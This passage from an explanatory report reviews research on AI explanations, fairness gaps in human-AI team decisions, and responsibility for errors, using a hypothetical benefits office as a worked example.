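On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Teams reached 89% when people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. The teams achieved complementarity on all three tasks, but explanations, even those written by experts, did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone on any of them. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, though on the book reviews one kind helped in both cases. But on the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful when it came with expert explanations that adapted to its confidence, compared with 57% when they saw only its confidence.

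Newer experiments have mostly found the same thing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Correct decisions rose by about 3 percentage points because the AI was usually right, but participants became no better at telling right advice from wrong. Even the best group scored 67%, below the 75% they would have scored by following the AI every time.

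Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. When the two agreed, people overrode only 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they couldn't see the assessments. But Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right, and both assessments came from the same model. A benefits office could easily create the same misleading agreement by showing a score next to a summary when neither tool has processed the letter. Disagreement between the two assessments, which might have prompted a closer look, had no effect on decisions.

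Marusich and colleagues used their GPT-4o rationales to help 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Neutral rationales significantly increased reliance compared with the prediction alone, but none of the three styles significantly changed accuracy. An unplanned analysis suggests this is because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. GPT-4o is old, but they compared its texts with those of newer models and do not expect a very different result. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, likewise found that written reasoning increased overreliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect.

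### Where explanations have helped

The clearest recent exception is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by Cohen, Feng and colleagues. They gave people logic questions from the law-school admission test and an AI that answered six out of ten correctly. The table shows the results for four kinds of support.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Right answers |
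|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

"Recovered" means that the person rejected the wrong answer and found the right one. The language model's explanations improved both rates, and the team beat the AI's 60%. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't establish complementarity. Each condition also had only 20 people.

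The same team found nothing like this with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one study, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

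Verifiability would explain much of the contrast. A reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, but has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes, much as with the written directions through a maze. Verifiability does not explain why the experts' arguments helped so much less than the language model's. The groups were small, so someone should repeat the experiment before an office relies on its results.

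Evidence from medicine also shows that the form of an explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 real cases, using a short clinical description and at least one scan. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press report, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the AI. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. LMU Klinikum (2026), a Munich hospital, suggests that step-by-step explanations help because they make the AI's assumptions visible. Doctors can then check those assumptions against the scan, which they can't do with a bare list.

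Highlighting can work for the same reason. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when a map showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI. A radiologist can check the marked spot for a lesion, but a caseworker who sees "income" in bold has much less information for judging whether the AI is right.

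Some evidence also supports showing people similar past cases. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier studies by Chen and colleagues, one with tabular data and one with text, in which people had no AI, an AI that marked important features, or an AI that showed similar examples. Only the AI that showed examples improved overall performance.

Explanations have had mixed effects on performance in medicine. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that measured these effects. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. An office therefore has little reason to assume that its own explanations help.

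One simple check is to show people nonsense explanations and see whether they still follow the advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test for an AI that recommends insulin doses. The researchers randomly shuffled the features and their contributions in 10 cases, then showed clinicians the faulty explanations without telling them. An office could do the same with closed files. If caseworkers follow the advice as often with shuffled explanations as with real ones, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

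### Explaining while the work is under way

In these experiments, the AI gives its advice once and the person decides. An agent, however, makes many smaller choices as it works, and an explanation at the end may come too late for the person to change them. In the Delft University of Technology doctoral thesis *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) studies what such an agent should tell its human teammate, with firefighting as a main example.

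Verhagen distinguishes disclosing information from clarifying it. A robot discloses information when it reports where it is going next, and clarifies it when it adds why it chose that place. Experiments in simulated environments showed that the effect of both depends on interdependence, or how much the person and the agent need each other to do the task. There was also initial evidence that acting jointly helps people judge more accurately how far to trust the agent. This is plausible, because people who work alongside an agent see it succeed and fail at particular steps, which they would not see if they only received its report.

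In morally sensitive situations, people took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences of a decision. They also preferred to be more involved rather than give the agent more autonomy. A greater sense of responsibility is valuable in an office where caseworkers can otherwise attribute their decisions to the red label, although it does not by itself make those decisions better.

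Verhagen applied these ideas in a system for firefighting robots. Firefighters usually steer such robots by camera, which is hard when visibility is poor. The new system proposes intermediate destinations, explains them, and drives the robot there by itself. The firefighter therefore learns the reason for each destination in time to send the robot elsewhere.

A benefits agent could work similarly. Before calculating eligibility, it could report that it is about to use the March payslip because it has found no later one, and that this would put the applicant above the income limit. A caseworker who has read the letter could then stop it. But if the agent reported every step, the caseworker would soon stop reading, so it should save such messages for steps that could change the outcome. Verhagen's studies paired one person with one agent, so an office would have to find out whether the approach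 works for someone supervising several agents.

### Matching the explanation to its purpose

| Purpose | Suitable explanation | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| **Caseworker judges one recommendation** | The facts the AI used, with links to the documents, and a list of documents it did not read | The team makes more right decisions than with the advice alone, and caseworkers get better at telling right advice from wrong |
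| **Applicant understands and contests the decision** | The actual reasons for the decision, with a counterfactual about a fact the applicant can check | Given a decision with a planted mistake, people can find it and name the evidence that would correct it |
| **Auditor checks the system** | Faithful attributions and counterfactuals for many files, and access to run the model again | The auditor finds a fault planted in a test copy of the model and correctly predicts how outputs change with the inputs |
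| **Caseworker works alongside an agent** | The agent's next important step, the reason for it and its likely consequence, before the agent takes it | The caseworker stops more wrong steps without stopping more right ones |

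## Measuring and reducing unfairness in the joint decision

Caseworkers can stop more of the AI's errors and still leave the joint decision unfair if they mostly stop the errors that hurt one group. In the hypothetical office, the AI wrongly advises refusing the same share of eligible people in group A and group B. After caseworkers review that advice, the office wrongly refuses eligible people in group B more than three times as often as those in group A. Auditing the AI alone would not reveal this disparity, because it arises during the caseworkers' review.

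### How to compare two groups

A hypothetical batch, separate from the office's 1,000 files, has 100 applicants from each of two towns. In the first town 80 are eligible, and in the second 50 are. In both towns the office wrongly refuses 10% of eligible applicants and pays 20% of ineligible ones.

| Measure | How to calculate it | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Grants / all applicants | 76 / 100 = 76% | 55 / 100 = 55% |
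| False negative rate | Wrong refusals / eligible applicants | 8 / 80 = 10% | 5 / 50 = 10% |
| False positive rate | Wrong grants / ineligible applicants | 4 / 20 = 20% | 10 / 50 = 20% |
| Predictive value of a grant | Right grants / all grants | 72 / 76 = 95% | 45 / 55 = 82% |
| Predictive value of a refusal | Right refusals / all refusals | 16 / 24 = 67% | 40 / 45 = 89% |

Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups, equality of opportunity means equal false negative rates, and equalised odds means equal false negative and false positive rates. These names fit when "positive" means the outcome people want, here a grant. In criminal justice, "positive" usually means a prediction that someone will reoffend, so a false positive is a person whom the court wrongly treats as dangerous.

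The office makes each kind of mistake equally often in both towns, yet a third of the refusals in the first town are wrong, compared with a ninth in the second. The cause is the base rate, the share of applicants who are eligible. If *p* is the base rate, the predictive value of a grant is

*p*(1 − FNR) / [*p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR]

where FNR and FPR are the two error rates. If the error rates are the same in both towns and *p* differs, the predictive values must differ too, unless the office never makes a wrong grant. Equalising the selection rates instead would mean granting 21 more claims in the second town, and at least 16 of those would go to people who aren't eligible.

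This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have a high risk score (Schöffer, 2023, *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making*). The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores had equal predictive value for both groups. Chouldechova and, independently, Kleinberg and colleagues then proved that no tool can meet all of these standards at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

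An office therefore has to choose a measure, and it can do so sensibly by asking which mistake does the most harm and who can suffer it. A wrong refusal leaves an eligible family without rent money, so this office should compare false negative rates. A fraud unit that decides whose bank records to open does the most harm when it picks innocent people, so it should compare how often it picks them in each group. The predictive value of a refusal helps whoever handles appeals estimate how many refusal letters from each town deserve a second look.

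Selection rates suit decisions that share out something scarce, such as job interviews. An organisation can also calculate them from ordinary records, whereas calculating error rates requires knowing which decisions were right. Often nobody can know this, because the outcome is seen only for some decisions, a problem called selective labels. For example, an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

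### The gap in the final decisions

The office's 1,000 applicants include 400 eligible people in each group. The table shows how many of them each way of deciding wrongly refuses.

| Way of deciding | Group A | Group B | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 40 (10%) | 64 (16%) | 6 points |
| AI alone | 40 (10%) | 40 (10%) | 0 points |
| Team | 14 (3.5%) | 48 (12%) | 8.5 points |

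Caseworkers override 30 of the AI's 40 wrong refusals in group A, but only 10 of the 40 in group B. They also refuse the benefit to 4 eligible people in group A and 18 in group B whom the AI would have approved. The team therefore wrongly refuses 40 − 30 + 4 = 14 people in group A and 40 − 10 + 18 = 48 in group B. Of the 34-person difference, 20 come from AI mistakes that caseworkers did not correct and 14 from mistakes they introduced.

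These numbers do not prove that the caseworkers are prejudiced. Members of Group B might get letters in a language they read poorly, or they might more often have irregular work that is hard to document. The 48 people are eligible whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on it, so the office would have to read the files to find out.

Which of the three ways of deciding is fairest depends on how fairness is measured. The team wrongly refuses the fewest people, 62 compared with 80 for the AI and 104 for the caseworkers. Someone who wants the smallest gap between the groups would choose the AI alone and put the team last. Someone who cares most about the group that does worse would also choose the AI alone (10%), but would prefer the team (12% for group B) to the caseworkers (16%).

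A manager could defend the team by pointing out that both groups do better than they did under caseworkers alone. That is a strong argument against going back, which would narrow the gap by 2.5 points but deny the benefit to 42 more eligible people, 16 of them in group B.

But it is a weak argument for leaving things as they are. Using the same AI, the same caseworkers corrected three quarters of its wrong refusals in group A and one quarter in group B. Members of group B can object that they get a worse review than other applicants today, and the fact that they used to be treated even worse does not answer that objection. The gap between the groups is thus a good way to detect the problem, but the office also needs to look at the rate in each group when choosing a remedy, because it could close the gap by wrongly refusing 34 more people in group A.

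### Recruiters with and without an algorithm

Real teams sometimes narrow gaps. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County narrowed the gap their score would have produced, and recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, seem to have done something similar. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an algorithm listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through this list before doing their own search, or skip the list. The software hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

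Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity. They inferred gender from first names where candidates had not stated it.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's to men's selection rate |
|---|---|
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Top of the algorithm's list, if Jobindex had contacted them automatically | 0.699 |
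| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |

By a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Only the algorithm working without recruiters falls below 0.8, although Kaya and Bogers use the threshold purely for illustration. They conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together are more than the sum of their parts.

The data support part of this. On vacancies where recruiters used the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 and the candidates recruiters chose to contact from it had a ratio of 0.791, so the recruiters' choices were more balanced than the algorithm's. Candidates on more balanced lists responded positively about as often as those on less balanced ones, so greater balance had no obvious downside.

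The advantage of the combination over recruiters alone is much less certain, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. The algorithm's own ratio was 0.710 on the vacancies where they used the list and 0.699 on all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The two sets of vacancies therefore differed by about 0.03 in the algorithm's output alone. The recruiters' ratios were 0.854 with the list and 0.813 without it, a difference of only 0.041. (The paper gives this difference as 0.063, which does not match its own averages.) Most of the apparent benefit could come from differences between the vacancies rather than from using the list.

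A selection rate also can't show whether recruiters passed over better-qualified women. Some of the imbalance arises because men and women look for different jobs, but it persists within occupations. In childcare, women own 64% of the CVs, yet recruiters contacted them at only 0.73 times the rate of men. Women were over-represented in 13 of 87 job categories. Hiding names and photos evidently had not produced parity.

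### Overseers who know the AI discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the common assumption that human overseers will notice discriminatory recommendations and reject them. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

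One third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how much people followed the advice. To measure discrimination, Gaudeul and colleagues estimated how much an applicant's gender or nationality changed the chance of being chosen when age, education, income and interview score were the same. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but bias by nationality did not decrease. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

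This suggests that human oversight cannot be relied on to neutralise a biased model, but the professionals did not simply follow the AI. Even when it clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Their own stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, influenced their choices to the same extent in all three groups. A fair AI thus contributes a fair recommendation but does not remove people's own bias from the decision. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

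### Harsh mistakes and revealing explanations

Overseers may also be less willing to correct an AI's mistakes in one direction than in the other. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right, so teachers could work out that the correct mark was 8 or, in other versions, 2. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI, then asked the teachers for their own mark.

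When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the correct mark if they believed a colleague had given the 5, and 1.58 points if they believed an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label had no clear effect. The researchers call the distance from the correct mark a "grading fairness gap", but the trial did not measure a gap between groups of students.

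The result still matters for group fairness, because an AI often makes more harsh mistakes about one group than another. If people are reluctant to correct these mistakes, more of that difference remains in the final decisions. In the benefits office, such a mistake would be a wrong "refuse". Teachers who thought the AI was competent tended to leave more of its harsh mark in place, but they gave this opinion only after marking, so it may not have been the cause. The effect was clearest among younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, though their differences from other teachers were uncertain.

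Explanations can also change whose mistakes people correct. In an online experiment for the thesis mentioned above, Schöffer found that people relied on an AI differently when its explanation disclosed that it had used sensitive information, such as gender, and that this difference had opposite effects on the fairness of decisions. The same might happen in an office where the screen listed "nationality" among the reasons for a refusal. Caseworkers would probably become suspicious and override more of those refusals, but a refusal based on postcode would not seem suspicious, even if postcode was largely a proxy for nationality. A supplier could therefore make its model look fairer by removing the nationality field, which would leave caseworkers with no apparent reason to object.

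### The parole experiment

If overseers don't correct for bias they have only heard about, showing it to them as they decide might help. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report that it does in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans without legal training to grant or deny parole to people described in short profiles. Participants decided alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between two groups of parole candidates. The average difference was largest when participants decided alone and smallest when they saw the chart.

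However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and absolute gaps shrink by chance as the number of decisions grows. With 8 decisions, a participant judged four Black and four white candidates. Someone with no bias might easily get three right in one group and two in the other, which counts as a gap of 25 points. If the next participant's luck runs the other way, that also counts as 25 points, because the absolute value removes the sign, so the two never cancel out. For someone who is right with probability *a* in both groups and judges *n* people from each, the average gap is approximately

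√(2/π) × √(2*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*)

Participants were right about 60% of the time in every condition. The formula then gives 28, 20 and 14 points, and an exact calculation gives 27, 19 and 14.

| Average gap in accuracy | Alone, 8 decisions | With AI, 16 decisions | With AI and chart, 32 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from an unbiased person | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Observed between ethnic groups | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
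| Observed between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

Counting more decisions could therefore explain the whole decline. The observed gaps are slightly smaller than expected, probably because the calculation treats every profile as equally difficult. Gaps due to chance are smaller when some profiles are easy and others hard.

Daish and colleagues anticipated the objection. Before the study, they tested it in a simulation with synthetic data and found that the unequal numbers of decisions made no significant difference. That result is hard to reconcile with the size of the expected effect. With 48 unbiased participants, the expected fall of 13 points from the first condition to the last is more than three times its standard error, so a simulation that copied the design should usually have detected it. The paper does not describe the simulation in enough detail to explain the discrepancy.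 Daish and colleagues also explain that they used absolute gaps because a participant biased against one group would otherwise cancel out a participant biased against the other. This is reasonable, but the gap that chance produces still has to be subtracted.

Other features of the experiment make chance a more likely explanation than the chart. The researchers made the AI's recommendations wrong as often as right and generated the charts from random numbers, so neither contained useful information. The gap between men and women fell as much as the gap between ethnic groups, although the chart concerned only ethnicity. Daish and colleagues write that it is unclear why participants became fairer.

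They also report that the average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% with the chart. But half of the candidates in each condition had reoffended, so someone who is right 60% of the time overall must also be right in more than half of their denials. The 45% figure may reflect how the calculation treated participants who denied parole to few or none of the eight candidates.

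A fair test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition. With the existing data, the researchers could shuffle the group labels among each participant's decisions many times to find the gap that chance produces. They could then subtract it from the measured gap. Until someone does this, there is little reason to add such charts to a caseworker's screen, especially since participants rated the version with the chart significantly harder to use.

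### Where to intervene

An office can try to reduce the gap by changing the model, the screen, the staffing or the rules for overriding. The table shows how one change of each kind would affect the 1,000 applications, if it worked as described and nothing else changed.

| Change | Wrongly refused in A | Wrongly refused in B | Gap | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 48 | 8.5 points | 860 |
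| Model: the AI never wrongly refuses anyone in group B | 14 | 18 | 1 point | 890 |
| Screen: caseworkers correct as many of the AI's wrong refusals in B as in A | 14 | 28 | 3.5 points | 880 |
| Staffing: a second reader checks every refusal and catches half of the wrong ones | 7 | 24 | 4.25 points | 891 |
| Override rule: caseworkers may not turn "grant" into "refuse" | 10 | 30 | 5 points | 852 |

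Even an AI that made no wrong refusals in group B, which no supplier could promise, would leave a gap, because caseworkers would still refuse 18 eligible people there against its advice. Improving the model is still worthwhile when it causes the problem, as the generic AI did in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues. Their fair version was less accurate in cross-validation, at 84.5% compared with about 91% for the generic one. Adjusting the AI to favour group B and so offset the caseworkers' refusals would treat identical files differently by group, which anti-discrimination law may forbid.

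There is little evidence for changes to the screen. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned of this risk reported noticing mistakes by the AI, compared with 82% of the others. But participants classified samples rather than making decisions about people, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the grading trial, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, and the team is developing training for teachers based on this idea. The office's practice files should therefore include some from group B in which the AI wrongly recommended refusal. Listing unread documents on the screen would also help group B more if its members' circumstances more often appear only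 in letters.

Adding a second reader looks like the most promising option. The team refuses 184 of the 1,000 applications, and 62 of those refusals are wrong. The second reader would check only the refused files, and nobody would need to know which group an applicant belongs to. The calculation assumes that the second reader catches mistakes equally well in both groups and never reverses a correct refusal. A second reader who misses the same things as the first caseworker would help group A more than the other group, so the office should choose second readers who can, for instance, read the languages applicants write in.

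Before it changes its staff, the office should find out whether the gap comes from a few caseworkers or from all of them. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, so replacing individual recruiters would have achieved little. But among the Kentucky judges Albright studied, differences between judges explained most of the racial gap. If group B's files mostly go to one overworked team, distributing files at random may reduce the gap more than any training.

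The strict override rule would narrow the gap to 5 points, but the team would get eight fewer decisions right. It would prevent 22 wrong refusals but also stop caseworkers from correcting 30 of the AI's wrong grants. A milder rule would let caseworkers turn "grant" into "refuse" only if they cite a document that contradicts the AI's data and a colleague agrees. This would also give caseworkers some of the guidance that the professionals in the European experiment asked for. But the rule would not reduce the 30 wrong refusals in group B that caseworkers do not correct. If the office combined it with a screen that raised corrections in group B to the level of group A, each group would have 10 wrong refusals.

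Another approach is to help decision-makers change their own habits. *Learning Representational Disparities* proposes a small neural network that learns how people currently decide, then finds the simplest change to those decisions that would equalise later outcomes for two groups. For example, if landlords discriminate against one group, an agency that gives housing vouchers to both groups at the same rate will still leave that group with fewer homes, so the method may recommend giving it more vouchers. The researchers tested the method on existing datasets, so it is unknown whether people would accept and follow its recommendations.

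EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, suggests the simpler step of giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This has the same statistical problem as the parole study. Suppose a caseworker wrongly refuses 10% of eligible people in both groups. If the office checks 20 eligible applicants from each group, the measured gap between the groups will average about 7 points by chance alone, nearly as large as the team's real gap of 8.5 points. The office should therefore look for a gap across all its caseworkers first, and give each caseworker individual figures only once it has several hundred reviewed files for that person.

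## Assigning responsibility and recording decisions

In the worked example, the team wrongly refuses 62 eligible people. The office owes each of them an explanation and a correction, and somebody has to bear the blame or the cost. These responsibilities may fall to different parties. Only the caseworker knows why they followed the red label, only the office can pay the arrears, and the supplier may be at fault for software with no field for the applicant's letter. Disciplining the caseworker settles the blame but doesn't give the applicant the arrears or an explanation.

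In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) similarly distinguish four kinds of responsibility: culpability, which means deserving blame; the everyday duty to give other people one's reasons; an official's duty to explain decisions to the public; and active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. They do not separately list correcting a decision, which is often what a wrongly refused applicant needs most.

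### Whether anyone deserves the blame

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so its makers and users can do neither. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed.

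*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues the opposite, using the example of a driver with epilepsy. The driver has a seizure, loses control of the car and injures a cyclist, but is still responsible because they chose to take a known risk. Similarly, an office whose AI is wrong in 15% of cases knows that it will misjudge some applicants, even if it can't tell which. This is a convincing reason to hold the office responsible, because it chose the system, but it is less convincing for a caseworker who had no say in the choice. The argument also doesn't rule out a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

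Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist but argue that they need not be a moral problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable precautions for AI. They also worry that people who can legitimately escape blame have less incentive to prevent mistakes. As the handbook chapter points out, a programmer can sometimes fix a fault without anyone being punished, but somebody first has to notice the fault and want to fix it.

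In a benefits office, the more common difficulty is probably that too many people contributed to a decision. The same difficulty arose after the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was already unstable. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to establish who was responsible for what. Software can add to this confusion. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, it moves discretion from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. They cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

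### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is unclear, the person closest to the accident often takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, however, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technological system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank. The automated system received that information, but the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A presidential commission described wider problems at the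 plant, yet concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but objects to treating them in isolation.

A caseworker whose screen doesn't mention an unread letter is in a similar position. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research suggesting that operators tend to blame themselves for a team's failures but share the credit for its successes.

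### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is partly an attempt to prevent these problems through design. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two necessary conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tracking and tracing. Both apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and rules.

Tracking requires the arrangement to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It gave the right answers, but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. One way to test tracking is therefore to change a fact that matters and see whether the result changes. Losing a job matters to a benefit claim, but the office's AI gives 35% with or without the letter, so it fails the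 test. The team can pass if caseworkers read the letters and act on them. The office could also send every file with a letter straight to a caseworker, much as a city could give driverless cars separate lanes to keep them away from cyclists.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it does and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the supplier's engineers know the model never receives letters but assume it is the caseworkers' job to deal with this. The caseworkers accept responsibility for the decisions but believe the model has processed the whole file. A person approves every decision, but nobody meets both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders.

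They accept that a system under meaningful human control can still do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war is in control of it, and is therefore culpable. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) raises the harder problem that the relevant reasons don't always favour one action. For the applicant who left a job to care for a parent, for instance, there may be no single right answer for the system to track.

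Kozlovski also discusses a manager who rejects a job candidate on the recommendation of an accredited system with a hidden bias against Black women. Baum and colleagues, who devised the example, argue that the manager is not to blame, because he had no access to the reasons for the recommendation. Even if they are right, the company owes the candidate an explanation and a new decision.

### Targeting in war

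The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where people may have very little time to exercise it. In the UK government's 2024 concept note, which is early thinking rather than doctrine, Walker and Smeddle point out that a driver can check a navigation instruction by looking out of the window for the street name. A commander can't so easily check a recommendation based on masses of data, and an enemy may have hidden or falsified some of the data.

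Walker and Smeddle mention the outcry over civilian deaths associated with Israel's use of an AI system called Lavender to identify Hamas targets. They cite an April 2024 Guardian report that put the number of targets at 37,000. Checking each for ten minutes would take one person more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. A force that wants results in days must assign many people or give each target much less time. An officer who approves a target in a few seconds has little control despite being in the loop.

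Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues instead that commanders can keep control by following proper targeting procedures before they deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can be exercised in advance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to assess beforehand, including the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over. Commanders may be unable to make these assessments even if procedures require them.

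Walker and Smeddle ask how far back in the development chain the blame for a catastrophic failure should go. At the least, whoever sets the number of targets and the time for each should be held responsible when that pace makes checks impossible. The same applies to a manager who sets a caseworker's daily quota.

### How jurors judge people who reject advice

Researchers have also tested how people assign blame when a professional follows or rejects an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor who consulted an AI and then made a decision that harmed a patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with data from 2023 and 2024. They added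 German participants, including doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

In the story, a woman with ovarian cancer receives either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. The AI has recommended either the dose she receives or the other one. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table regroups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

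| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public (1,202) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors (248) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a typo.) Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed, whichever dose the patient received. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.29 points, so the AI's agreement protected the doctor at least as well as following ordinary medical practice. The AI's agreement made a clear difference among the German doctors only for the nonstandard dose, and among the German public only for the standard dose.

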